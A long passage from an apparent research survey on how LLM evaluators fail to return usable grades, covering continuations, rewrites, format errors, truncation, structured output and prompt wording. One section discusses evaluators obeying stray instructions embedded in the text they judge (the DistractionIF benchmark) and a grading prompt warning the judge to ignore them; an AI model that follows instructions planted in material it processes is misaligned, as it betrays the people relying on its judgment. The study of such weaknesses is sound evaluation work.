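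The mechanism is clearer for Google's RECITATION label. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* explains that the model stops because its output may resemble certain data, and advises making the prompt and its context more distinctive. Suppose two chatbots answer the same request for a poem, and one copies a famous poem. An evaluator that quotes a few lines before scoring might trigger the filter only for the copied one. Daniel suspected something similar with his legal documents and asked Google whether including long passages word for word in the prompt makes these stops more likely.

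Safety classifiers could have the same effect, because the candidate text is part of the request. A harmless question about a software bug might get a general explanation from one model and a working exploit from another, and a classifier might block only the request to grade the exploit. The exploit would then go ungraded instead of receiving a low grade.

The African-language study doesn't show how often this happens, because its table breaks down rejections by prompt and language but not by the content of the reply. A direct test would pair each question with several replies, including a harmless one and an empty one. If the evaluator declined to score any of them, the question would be the likely trigger. If it declined only some, and did so consistently across repeated runs, the reply would matter too.

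## Rewriting or continuing the text instead of scoring it

Some LLM evaluators continue or rewrite the candidate text instead of scoring it or refusing. Researchers have published examples of both behaviors, but none of the recent studies discussed here counts them separately, so their frequency among current evaluators is unknown. The two behaviors probably have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with the other.

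### How a continuation starts

Each token of a model's answer depends on everything before it. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>n</sub>*, the probability of the whole answer is

*P*(*a* | *x*) = Π<sub>i</sub> *p*(*a<sub>i</sub>* | *x*, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>i−1</sub>).

The first token has a large effect because all the later ones depend on it. If the model starts with "4", the answer is probably a grade, but if it starts with the next word of an unfinished sentence, it will probably go on to complete that sentence.

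Suppose the summary in the bridge prompt is missing its last two words and ends with "Repairs will last until". In ordinary writing, a date would come next. The instruction to answer with one digit is still in the prompt, but several sentences earlier. The table shows the most natural next text for a base model.

| End of the prompt | Likely next text |
|---|---|
| "Repairs will last until 3 May." | Another sentence about the bridge, or a new paragraph |
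| "Repairs will last until" | "3 May", or some other date |
| "Repairs will last until", then a new line with "Score (1–5):" | A digit from 1 to 5 |

A researcher could test these predictions by giving an evaluator the same summaries, both whole and cut short, with and without the score line, and counting the continuations in each of the four conditions. None of the studies discussed here did this.

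Even the strict parser that Xu and colleagues used would parse "3 May" as a grade of 3, because the continuation starts with a digit on the scale.

### What training, templates, delimiters and cues change

Chat training and a chat template should both make continuation less likely. With a template, the model's first token comes after a marker that opens its turn, not directly after the text being judged. ChatGPT had both the training and the template in 2023, but it still apparently finished a summary that had broken off.

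A template only helps a model that has learned it. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* tested this on an unfinished version of its model, which had been trained with one Portuguese template. The test posed factual questions in three variants of that template and three chat formats the model had never seen. On four questions, the model gave the tokens it wrote an average probability of 0.656 with the familiar template and 0.347 with the unseen formats.

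In the unfamiliar formats, the model's answers strayed far from the questions. Asked about the football club Flamengo in the Vicuna format, the model wrote a fan-forum thread with visitors' comments and an invented web address. In another format, it responded to a question about photosynthesis by describing a photo. The model seems to have treated the unfamiliar markers as part of a document and continued it.

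This is only indirect evidence about evaluators. The model has 1.7 billion parameters, it was answering questions rather than grading, and the test was very small. The probabilities don't measure accuracy, since the model also gave wrong answers with its own template. But the result is a good reason to check the template before concluding that an open model grades badly.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a grading prompt with a labelled line before and after the candidate text. The prompt instructs the evaluator to treat everything between those lines as the text to grade and to reply with only a whole number from 0 to 9. An end marker should make continuation less likely, because it shows where the text ends even if the last sentence is unfinished.

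A closing cue such as "Score:" works best when the model's answer comes directly after it. The cue is usually inside the user's message, so the chat template's markers separate it from the reply. It then works more as a reminder than as the start of a line to complete. With an open model, a researcher can put the cue after the marker that opens the reply.

A weak model may fail to give a score even when the prompt ends with a cue for one. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, asked nine GPT models to grade translations with prompts that ended in "Score:", "Stars:" or "Class:". Ada, one of the smallest, often recited the rating scale. One answer began "0 = no meaning preserved", gave 1 as "perfect meaning and grammar", and continued through the numbers with labels such as "excellent" and "very good". Another listed three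 of the scale's descriptions and gave no score. The paper reports similar behaviour from GPT-2, an older base model, but prints only Ada's answers.

Ada was extending a pattern from the prompt, as the prediction account would suggest. But the pattern came from the instruction, not the translation, so these answers count here as malformed output rather than continuations. One of the printed answers contains a grade, "The translation is 1 out of 100," but Kocmi and Federmann write that neither model gave replies in the scoring range. They conclude that the two models weren't powerful enough to understand the prompts. Larger models did give usable scores with the same cues.

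### Rewriting as a different task

When a model rewrites the text, it treats the prompt as a request but does the wrong task. A grading prompt resembles an editing request because it includes a text, often a source, and words such as "coherent" and "accurate". Chat models get many requests to improve a text, so a model might do that more familiar task instead. In 2023, ChatGPT offered a summary "that is more accurate and relevant", which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

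If the explanation is right, an end marker should do little to prevent rewrites, because a model that rewrites the candidate text has already detected where it ends. Stating the task more clearly or including an example of a graded text seems more promising.

The best evidence comes from *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which gave 12 models 1,860 computer-written solutions to programming problems. For each solution, the model had to choose the letter for what would happen when the code ran, such as "passes every test" or "fails to compile". The prompt ended with a request for a single letter and then the words "The answer is". Some models wrote code or rephrased the problem instead. The paper's example, from Llama 3.1 8B, starts by defining a function called "max_sections".

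The evaluators chose from three, six or nine labels, depending on the version of the test. The table shows how often Llama gave no readable letter.

| Labels | No worked example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.06% (150 answers) | 11.34% (211) |
| 6 | 37.42% (696) | 8.71% (162) |
| 9 | 48.23% (897) | 12.15% (226) |

(The counts are calculated from the published percentages.) These rates combine code, refusals and badly formatted answers, so the share of rewrites is unknown. The problems, the solutions and the prompt's closing words were the same in all three versions, so the closing words alone can't explain the rise from 8% to 48%. The longer list of labels must have made the difference, perhaps by making the grading task harder or less familiar.

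A worked example greatly reduced the failures with six and nine labels, possibly because it gave Llama a pattern to copy, but it didn't help with three labels.

The paper's failure figures for some other models may be unreliable. The text singles out DeepseekCoder for its high failure rate, but the table lists its rate as less than 1% without a worked example, and CodeGemma's as 44% to 60%. The rows for CodeLlama and Mistral-Nemo are identical in all six figures, which looks like a copying mistake. Llama's high rates in the table do match the text.

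Llama's code could have been a corrected version of the candidate solution or a new attempt at the problem, and the printed fragment is too short to tell which. Variable names or an unusual method shared with the candidate solution would suggest that Llama had rewritten it.

### Obeying the candidate text

An evaluator can also rewrite the candidate text because the text contains an instruction. Suppose the bridge summary came from a shared draft and still included an editor's note, "(revise this paragraph)". If the evaluator revised the paragraph, its answer would look just like an unprompted rewrite, and a reader would have to check the candidate text to tell the difference.

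*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a test of whether models ignore stray instructions of this kind. Each item has one real task and a reference text with explicit boundaries. The text contains three distractors, such as a note that a mobile display allows only ten tokens. A model passes only if it does the task, ignores all three distractors and keeps the right format.

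Among Qwen3 models answering without a reasoning step, the average pass rate fell with size, from 65.97% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models read too much structure into the text and treat stray remarks as requests. The leading commercial models generally did better, but none was fully reliable.

To investigate the cause, Su and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of *N* tokens it is

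PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> log *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>)).

The ratio of the perplexity of distracted answers to that of correct ones was 2.24 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter one, so the difference between obeying the distractors and ignoring them was smaller for the larger model. But the distracted answers came from the largest Qwen3 model, while the correct ones came from Gemini 3 Pro. The distracted answers may have had lower perplexity for the 32-billion-parameter model partly because the two Qwen3 models produce similar text.

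Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. It lowered pass rates in Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters that use all their parameters for every token, but raised them in three models that use only some of them for each token. Training helped more consistently. After reinforcement learning on 2,000 examples, an 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and the text were in the same message, as in the bridge prompt, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt.

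These pass rates are weak evidence of how often an evaluator would return no grade. Scoring a text from 1 to 10 is only one of 13 tasks in the pool, and the averages combine it with tasks such as translation and summarising data in tables. Two of the other tasks are polishing a text and continuing it, so the failures described in this section would be correct answers there. A model can also fail the test and still give a score, for example by grading the text but putting its reasons in a numbered list because a distractor mentioned one.

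The study's own evaluator, GPT-4o, is more directly relevant. Its grading prompt included the reference texts with all their distractors. Su and colleagues checked 200 of its judgments for each of several models and found few disagreements, mostly in borderline cases. However, the prompt also included a list of the distractors, which someone grading ordinary text wouldn't usually have, and warned GPT-4o not to treat them as instructions.

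### Answering the question, or grading the wrong answer

When the candidate text is an answer to a question, the evaluator may answer the question itself instead of grading the candidate's answer. Asked to grade "In June" as a reply to "When will the bridge repairs end?", it might write "On 3 May". Similarly, some models in Bavaresco and colleagues' study tried to help with medical problems instead of labelling them.

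An evaluator might also grade the wrong text and still return a valid output. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, asked language models to mark answers to trivia questions as "correct" or "incorrect", with reference answers in the prompt. As a check, they replaced the answers being marked with dummies that were always "Yes", always "Sure", or a repeat of the question. All of these were wrong, yet some evaluators, notably Llama 2 70B, marked many of the "Yes" and "Sure" answers as correct.

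Thakur and colleagues hypothesize that an evaluator given an irrelevant answer may grade one of the reference answers instead, and so return "correct". Another possible cause is leniency. They estimate that when Llama 2 70B wasn't judging an answer accurately, it marked the answer correct 99% of the time. But leniency alone doesn't explain why the evaluators did much better with answers that repeated the question. The evaluators might also have treated "Yes" and "Sure" as agreement with the reference answer. Testing "No" and an unrelated word such as "Tuesday" would help distinguish these explanations.

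Dummy answers are a cheap way to find this problem, which doesn't show up in the invalid rate.

### The missing counts

Recent studies report plenty of unusable answers, but they don't show how many were rewrites or continuations:

- In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect grades, the parser could not read 28.4% of Qwen3 30B's answers or 22.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it failed on only 4 of 8,190.
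- *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that 5.8% of 52,500 judgments had no readable verdict. The smallest of its seven models failed 23% of the time.
- *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* separates answers that the parser could not read from those with empty fields, but doesn't divide them further.

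Xu and colleagues list the main types of failure for their seven evaluators, each of which failed less than 3% of the time. The list includes neither rewrites nor continuations, which suggests that both were rare with those evaluators and prompts, unless the parser found a number in some of them and stored it as a score.

Most studies would put both failures under "malformed", as Bellibatlu and colleagues do. But they also save the raw text of each malformed answer, so a reader could sort those answers by hand. The reader would also need the candidate texts, because a continuation can be mistaken for an unrelated sentence unless it is compared with the text it continues.

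## Wrong format, cut-off answers and empty answers

An evaluator can grade a text as instructed and still leave the researcher without a correct score. The table shows four ways this can happen with the bridge summary. In each case, the evaluator is prompted to give a comment and a score in JSON, a text format made of named fields.

| Failure | Answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong wrapper | `{"comment": "Clear and orderly", "score": 4` | The closing bracket is missing, so a JSON reader rejects the answer |
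| Cut-off answer | `{"comment": "The order is clear. The order is clear. The order` | The answer reaches the token limit before the score |
| Empty answer | `{"comment": "", "score": null}` | The JSON is valid but contains no score |
| Misread answer | `{"comment": "3 May comes abruptly", "score": 4}` | A parser that takes the first digit stores a 3 |

A better parser can recover the score when the evaluator put it in the wrong format or the original parser misread it, but not when the answer is empty or was cut off before the score.

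### Verdicts in the wrong wrapper

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared 37 chat models as evaluators, and began by checking whether they could keep to a format. They used 15 items about harm to a brand's reputation, because nothing in them was offensive enough to provoke a refusal. They set the temperature to 0.5 so that the answers would vary, and tested four formats:

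- an explanation followed by the verdict
- a verdict in double square brackets, anywhere in the answer
- a JSON object, with other text allowed around it
- a JSON object and nothing else.

Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably produced the brackets and the JSON object surrounded by other text. Only a few consistently returned JSON alone, and results were uneven for the verdict at the end. So the usual fault was extra text, which a parser can skip.

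Biskupski and Kleber kept only the 30 models that included valid JSON in at least 90% of their answers. With 15 items, a model could fail once (93%) but not twice (87%). The filter is rough because there are so few items. If failures are independent, a model with a true rate of 95% would be excluded about 17% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 80% would pass about 17% of the time.

Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and put stray spaces in field names and verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber didn't want to lose a leading model so early, so they changed their parser to accept these errors. That was sensible, since a person could read the verdicts. But they don't seem to have tried the looser parser on the seven models they excluded, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

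Later, on the full set of 534 items, most of the 12 finalists formatted about 99% of their answers correctly. The main exception was a prompt with worked examples, applied to 34 attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules. With that prompt, models of up to 32 billion parameters often got the format right in only 74–85% of cases, leaving five to nine badly formatted answers each. Some of the study's format errors were refusals. In others, GPT-4o-mini and two other models returned valid JSON but answered "somewhat_similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar".

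Mikhailov and colleagues published detailed rules for what their parser accepts. The parser looks for a verdict of A, B or a tie beside the name of each criterion. The table applies these rules to possible answers about relevance.

| Answer | Stored verdict |
|---|---|
| "Relevance: Response A" | A |
| "Relevance: A/B/Tie: B" | B |
| "Relevance: A/B/Tie" | none, because the evaluator copied the options without choosing |
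| "Relevance: B/Tie" | none, because two options remain |
| "Relevance: A", then later "Relevance: B" | none, because the verdicts conflict |
| "B", alone on the last line | B, but only if the prompt asked about a single criterion |
| Any answer over 10,000 characters | none |

Without such rules, a parser that took the first letter after the label would store the copied options as an A. The length rule should catch many answers in which the evaluator keeps repeating itself, even if they contain a verdict.

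These rules recover many verdicts. When each request asked for one verdict and no reasons, 74.4% of answers followed the format exactly, averaged over 12 evaluators, but the parser found a verdict in 91.7%. For Phi-4-mini, a small model, the figures were 8.1% and 69.3%. When each answer had to contain five verdicts, on average 76.9% of answers followed the format exactly and the parser recovered 90.5% of the verdicts. A tolerant parser therefore helps a lot with weak evaluators, but many of their verdicts are still missing.

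### Answers cut off before the verdict

In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, two evaluators compared pairs of chatbot answers to 80 prompts. Each evaluator saw every pair ten times in each order, for a total of 1,600 calls. The parser found no verdict in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs, but it found one in almost all of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

Gemini's failed answers had reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut them off before the verdict because the explanation came first. This made it look as if Gemini was ignoring the format. Explanations for this prompt usually take a few hundred tokens. The paper attributes the long ones to a known fault at temperature zero, in which a model repeats the same text until something stops it, and to the pilot's settings, which gave Gemini only 128 tokens for internal reasoning, the minimum allowed. A normal allowance would probably have prevented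 the loops, so 24% is a poor estimate of how often Gemini 2.5 Pro fails as an evaluator.

The failures were also unevenly spread across items. Most items received a verdict in at least nine of their ten runs, so the rest must have failed at least 38% of the time on average to produce the overall failure rate of 24%. One item failed in all ten runs. The paper found no identifiable type of prompt behind the failures, but some prompts evidently triggered the loop repeatedly. A higher token limit would help an evaluator that writes long answers, but not one stuck in a loop.

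A token limit can also be so low that the model returns no answer. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks for language models. One benchmark, SecEval, limited answers to five tokens, but Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests to GPT-5.4 failed. The benchmark's parser then searched the error messages for answer letters, and accidental matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

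Another benchmark, RedSage-Bench, cut off every response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while it was still reasoning, so it never gave an answer and scored zero. It scored 85.9% once the team let it finish and removed the reasoning before parsing. The models in both benchmarks were answering questions, not grading, but a grading program with the same settings would also lose its scores. It could also store false scores if it searched error messages for digits.

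### Valid answers with nothing in them

*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* tested eight evaluators on computer-written code comments in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. For each comment, the evaluator had to return JSON with codes for any errors and an overall label of correct, partially correct or incorrect. The team tried four prompt styles and capped answers at 10,000 tokens to stop endless repetition.

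Most evaluators rarely produced answers that the parser couldn't read, but gpt-oss-20b did so on more than 20% of prompts. The causes were broken JSON, repetition that continued until the output reached the length limit, and refusals that ignored the format. The parser could read nearly all of Qwen3-VL-235B's answers in most settings, but when the prompt asked the model to reason through seven steps, more than 60% of its answers in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch were valid JSON with empty fields.

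The same evaluator didn't have this problem with the other prompt styles. The team had translated every prompt in full, including the field names, so translation alone can't explain the empty answers. The reasoning prompt also required extra fields, including a written analysis and a confidence score for each error. Perhaps the model couldn't handle the longer form in these two languages, but the study doesn't test this.

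Empty answers are easy to mistake for real ones in this task because an empty list of error codes can be correct when the comment is good. The program has to check the overall label as well as the list, or it will record an empty answer as a finding of no errors.

### Verdicts that the parser misreads

The parser described earlier, which read INCORRECT as CORRECT, failed on properly worded verdicts. After that mistake, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* recommended checking an evaluator's results for impossible values before trusting any label. The transcripts had been saved, so they could be graded again in minutes, while generating new ones would have taken hours.

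Scores with more than one digit can also be misread. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B rated answers from 0 to 100. Averaging over the probabilities that a model gives to each possible number as its next token produces a finer score than the number it writes, but this works only if every score is a single token. A check before the main run showed that Qwen wrote one digit at a time, so this method would have read a coherence score of 85 as 8. The study discards answers that score low on coherence, so it would have discarded every answer, with no error message. The team used structured output instead.

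Different parsers can give identical answers very different scores. Berriche and colleagues found that the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% on RedSage-Bench when its whole answer had to match the reference exactly, and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. The benchmark reports both measures but doesn't designate either as the main one.

### A large run with almost no format errors

Berriche and colleagues' own evaluator, GPT-5.4 at temperature zero, had almost none of these problems. It graded ten models' answers to 48,662 questions in 486,620 calls. The prompt specified JSON with three fields: the graded model's answer, a verdict of CORRECT or INCORRECT, and a one-sentence justification.

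GPT-5.4 returned valid JSON in 100.0% of the 414,520 multiple-choice calls and 99.99% of the 72,100 open-ended ones. No call returned an error or an empty response. The prompt ended with an instruction to output only the JSON, and the team had a more tolerant parser as a fallback, which suggests that the format was not enforced.

The task was easier than most grading because the evaluator was given the correct answer and, for most questions, only had to compare letters. The run shows that a strong model can follow a simple format almost every time, but it provides little evidence about small models, long answers or questions of taste.

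Some grades were also wrong even though the JSON was valid. The evaluator's decisions were all correct in a random sample of 80, but people who checked 120 of the harder cases found seven errors. Two came from a task with true-or-false questions, where the formatting hint mixed up true-or-false answers with letters. On that task, Cohen's κ between GPT-5.4 and a second evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 0.73, compared with 0.99 overall. The team corrected the mismatch before calculating any scores.

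### How structured output and forced tool calls work

A model asked for JSON in a prompt can still write something else. Structured output prevents this by holding the model to a schema, supplied by the researcher, that lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all turn the schema into grammar rules. At every step, the software blocks any token that could not continue a valid answer.

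Suppose the model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*), and *V* is the set of allowed tokens. The new probability of an allowed token is

*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ<sub>v∈V</sub> *p*(*v*).

*Z* is the probability that the model would have chosen an allowed token anyway. If *Z* is close to 1, the rules change almost nothing.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) distinguishes format constraints, which fix only the layout, from validity constraints, which also limit the possible answers. For example, a format constraint might let a "score" field accept any number, while a validity constraint might allow only whole numbers from 1 to 5. Only a validity constraint would have stopped GPT-4o-mini from answering "somewhat_similar".

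A forced tool call has a similar effect. A language model can request that a program run a function, known as a tool, with values the model supplies. A researcher can define a tool that only receives a verdict, then use an interface setting that requires the model to call it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* did this with Claude, using a tool named "submit_pairwise_verdict", and used a schema with Gemini. The tool and the schema both put the explanation field before the verdict field, so the evaluator could still reason before it chose.

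Some software only tells the model in the prompt to call a tool, and the model can ignore this instruction, as *ClaimDB* (2026) points out. Providers' own features also differ in how strictly they enforce a schema, even between versions, according to *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026).

### The case for enforcing the format

If the software actually enforces the schema, a completed answer can't have a missing bracket, a misspelt field name or a label that isn't on the list. The parser also no longer has to find a number in a paragraph, so it is much less likely to misread one. This works even if the evaluator gets no better at following instructions.

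The results in *Pinned and Still Unstable* support the argument. After the team switched to schemas and forced tool calls, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every evaluator on every benchmark. Before the switch, Gemini had lost about 24% of its verdicts. Even at 99.8%, each evaluator could still be missing up to 100 of its 50,000 verdicts on the largest set of Arena-Hard comparisons. The team kept its text parser as a backup and stopped the run if more than 1% of answers failed.

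This improvement is hard to explain by the wrapper alone. Gemini's problem was repetition, and an explanation that repeats inside a JSON field should still run into the token limit. The paper suggests that the schema also made Gemini less likely to repeat itself. That is plausible, but the pilot and the much larger study it is compared with differed in more than the schema. Rerunning the pilot's 80 prompts with a schema, and separately with a normal reasoning allowance, would show which change matters.

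### What enforcement leaves unsolved

Structured output can't prevent a provider refusal, because a safety filter can block the request before the model writes anything. For example, Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three OpenAI reasoning models (o1, o1-mini and o3-mini) because content filters blocked some of the material the models were supposed to grade.

A schema also doesn't guarantee that the answer will fit within the token limit, because it restricts which token may come next, not how many tokens the evaluator will need. Putting the verdict before the explanation would make it less likely to be cut off, but the evaluator would then choose before reasoning. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, a verdict-first prompt did slightly worse on average than the same prompt with the explanation first, especially with smaller models.

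A schema that requires a comment may still accept an empty one. A list of allowed labels prevents an empty verdict, but it also forces the evaluator to pick a label even if it would otherwise have given none. More elaborate rules may not be available, since *ExtractBench* found that each provider supports only part of the standard language for writing schemas.

Even valid JSON isn't guaranteed in practice. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested three models on extracting facts from 115 audio-based items, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider also enforcing it. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

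| Model | Passed the JSON check, schema in prompt | Passed, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 of 115 | 110 of 115 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89 of 115 | 100 of 115 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 of 115 | 93 of 115 |

Enforcement helped both Gemini models, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with it, and none of the three reached 100%. The objects in this task are probably more complicated than a grade and a comment, but a researcher who turns on structured output should still keep counting invalid answers.

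### Turning a refusal into a score

An enforced format may also hide a refusal by replacing it with a score. Suppose an evaluator would answer the bridge prompt with "I cannot judge this summary", but the format allows only a digit from 1 to 5. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Next token | Model's own probability | Probability under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 98% | 0% |
| "1" | 1.0% | 50% |
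| "3" | 0.6% | 30% |
| "4" | 0.4% | 20% |

At temperature zero, the evaluator now returns a 1 every time. The program stores a valid, repeatable score, although the model was 98% likely to give no score. A poor summary would get the same 1, so nobody could use the scores to tell the two summaries apart.

*Z* can reveal what happened. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, works out here as

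KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ<sub>t</sub> *q*(*t*) log(*q*(*t*)/*p*(*t*)) = −log *Z*.

With *Z* at 0.02, as in the table, the divergence is about 3.9. If the model had been 99% likely to write a digit anyway, the divergence would be 0.01. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) credits Reddy and colleagues with the result that the distortion depends on this quantity. Someone running an open model could record *Z* and inspect the answers where it was very low. With JSON, they would have to record it from the first token, because the rules would block "I cannot" at the opening bracket. By the time the model reached the score, it might be likely to write a digit even without the rules.

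How often this happens in real grading is unknown. Researchers could find out by taking the items that an evaluator refuses to grade in free text, regrading them with an enforced schema, and comparing the results with human scores. If the schema only removed a habitual disclaimer, these scores should match human ones about as well as the evaluator's other scores do. Scores that clustered on one value regardless of quality would be arbitrary.

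Guessing can also improve an evaluator's apparent accuracy. *ClaimDB*, which asks models to choose one of three labels for a factual claim, notes that a model guaranteed to return a valid label has an accuracy floor of 33%. A model without that guarantee can score lower because of formatting errors, even if its underlying predictions are just as good.

The simplest protection is to add the "cannot tell" label suggested earlier to the schema. OpenAI's "refusal" string already lets its models decline for safety reasons. A schema can also let the model leave a field null. *Prober.ai* (2026), a writing tool that asks students questions about their essays, allows this for the field that quotes the passage behind each question, so the model doesn't have to invent a quotation.

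### Do forced formats change the scores?

A schema could change an evaluator's judgement even when the evaluator would not have refused. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) includes the test closest to grading. Eight models approved or denied requests, some of them accompanied by an emotional story, and 5,760 trials compared free-text answers with JSON. The story lowered the rate of one decision by 0.8 percentage points in free text and 0.5 in JSON, so the format made almost no difference to the story's effect, but the uncertainty was several points either way. This comparison also would not show whether a format made every model stricter both with and without the story.

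In the same test, the parser found a decision in all 2,880 free-text answers but in only 2,765 (96%) of the JSON ones, so JSON isn't necessarily easier to parse. However, the parser used several patterns to search the free text, and it may not have extracted the right decision every time.

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, enforcing a schema changed the accuracy of extracted values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. This suggests that enforcing a schema does little harm to the accuracy of current commercial models, but the result may not apply to evaluators, because judging the quality of a text is a different task from extracting facts.

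Small models may lose more accuracy when a format is enforced. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, argues that a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters may need to write out its intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema forces those steps into fields designed for software. *Repair, Not Improvement* reports Ray's finding that strict enforcement made every answer from models of this size valid but lowered accuracy. Ray recommends separately reporting the share of valid answers, accuracy, and the share of answers that are valid but wrong. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) also scores format and content separately, since a valid object can contain the wrong values.

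*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that models' results on school mathematics problems changed depending on where instructions appeared, including in field names. An evaluator might likewise respond differently to a field called "flaws" than to one called "comments", so researchers should publish the schema along with the prompt.

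A researcher could separate these effects in grading by borrowing the design of *Constrained Decoding*. It compares reasoning inside a JSON field, free reasoning followed by JSON, and free reasoning that a second step converts to JSON, each with and without enforcement. Running all six versions on texts with human grades would show whether a change in scores came from the JSON itself, the place where the evaluator reasons, or the tokens that enforcement blocks.

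## How prompt wording and system prompts change the failure rate

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to reduce invalid answers. It can be tried with any model and sometimes makes a large difference. But a wording that helps one evaluator may have no effect on a second and make a third fail more often, so copying a prompt that worked for someone else is risky.

### Four prompts for grading translations

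In 2023, Kocmi and Federmann compared four styles of prompt by having GPT models grade 106,758 translated segments, each roughly a sentence long:

- Direct assessment asks for a score from 0 to 100 and describes only the two ends of the scale.
- SQM (scalar quality metric) asks for the same score but gives four descriptions, from "No meaning preserved" to "Perfect meaning and grammar", without assigning numbers to the middle two.
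- The stars prompt asks for one to five stars and describes each rating.
- The classes prompt asks for one of five descriptions instead of a number.

Each style had one version with a human reference translation and one without. The table shows how many answers were invalid. A dash means the paper gives no count.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie | Davinci-002 | ChatGPT | Davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
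| Direct assessment, with reference | 750 | 8,048 | 7 | 565 | 0 |
| Direct assessment, no reference | 146 | 862 | 0 | 935 | 53 |
| SQM, with reference | 89,599 | 129 | 4,827 | 45 | 1,279 |
| SQM, no reference | 15,577 | 95,131 | 1,763 | 59 | 1 |
| Stars, with reference | 18,074 | – | 135 | 1,064 | 58 |
| Stars, no reference | – | 86,593 | 135 | 1,924 | 1 |
| Classes, with reference | 74 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
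| Classes, no reference | 115 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

GPT-4 had no invalid answers with any of the four prompts for which the paper gives its counts.

Kocmi and Federmann are a little generous in concluding that, apart from SQM, less than 1% of answers were invalid for almost every pair of model and prompt. Outside SQM, four of the 31 published counts exceed 1% of answers, and Curie gave invalid answers for 81% of segments with the stars prompt and no reference.

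The SQM prompt may have led weaker models to answer with a description instead of a number. Ada, the weakest GPT-3 model in the study, did this in both of its printed SQM answers. The classes prompt asks for a description, and it had almost no failures with any model. Part of the difference in failure rates between the two prompts may come from what the study accepted as an answer. The failure counts for the stars prompt also depend on the parser, which had to recognise "two", two asterisks, "two stars" and number words in the language of the translation.

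An evaluator can give few invalid answers and still judge poorly. With the classes prompt and a reference, Curie gave 12 invalid answers, but it ranked pairs of translation systems correctly only 43.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The effect of prompt wording also depended on the model. Davinci-002 failed far more often with SQM than with direct assessment (4,827 times against 7, with a reference), while ChatGPT failed less often with SQM (45 against 565). Removing the reference from the SQM prompt cut Babbage's failure rate from 84% to 15% but raised Curie's from 0.1% to 89%. Both models were given the same segments, so the reversal must come from the models.

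### Retries can hide the failure rate

When an answer was invalid, Kocmi and Federmann raised the temperature step by step and kept the first answer that fell in the allowed range. A few segments still had no score. The published counts show how often the first answer failed, which readers could not tell from the final scores.

If each attempt fails independently with probability *f*, all *k* attempts fail with probability *f<sup>k</sup>*. An evaluator that fails 20% of the time would leave 0.006% of its scores missing after six attempts. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of how six multimodal models rate culturally ambiguous items, allows up to five retries and tightens the instruction each time. In practice, some items fail repeatedly, so retries recover fewer scores than the formula predicts.

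The recovered scores also come from a different temperature or prompt than the rest. This hardly matters if they make up under 1% of the total, but at Curie's 81%, most of the scores would come from settings the researcher had not chosen.

### JudgeSense: the same request in different words

The four translation prompts differ in scale and layout as well as wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues built their benchmark, JudgeSense, to measure the effect of wording alone. It has 880 items in four tasks:

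- 250 statements to mark as true or false
- 250 summaries to rate for coherence
- 250 pairs of medical passages, where the evaluator picks the one more relevant to a query
- 130 pairs of chatbot answers, where the evaluator picks the better answer to a question.

The team wrote five instructions for each task and assigned two of them to each item. For example, one reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and another reads "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Each of the 25 evaluators received both wordings twice. In the two tasks with pairs of texts, the evaluator also received each pair in both orders.

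The 2026 revision replaces a version that the team withdrew after review. One instruction in the old version asked whether the text contained errors, so "YES" meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere. As a result, an evaluator that answered both wordings correctly seemed to contradict itself.

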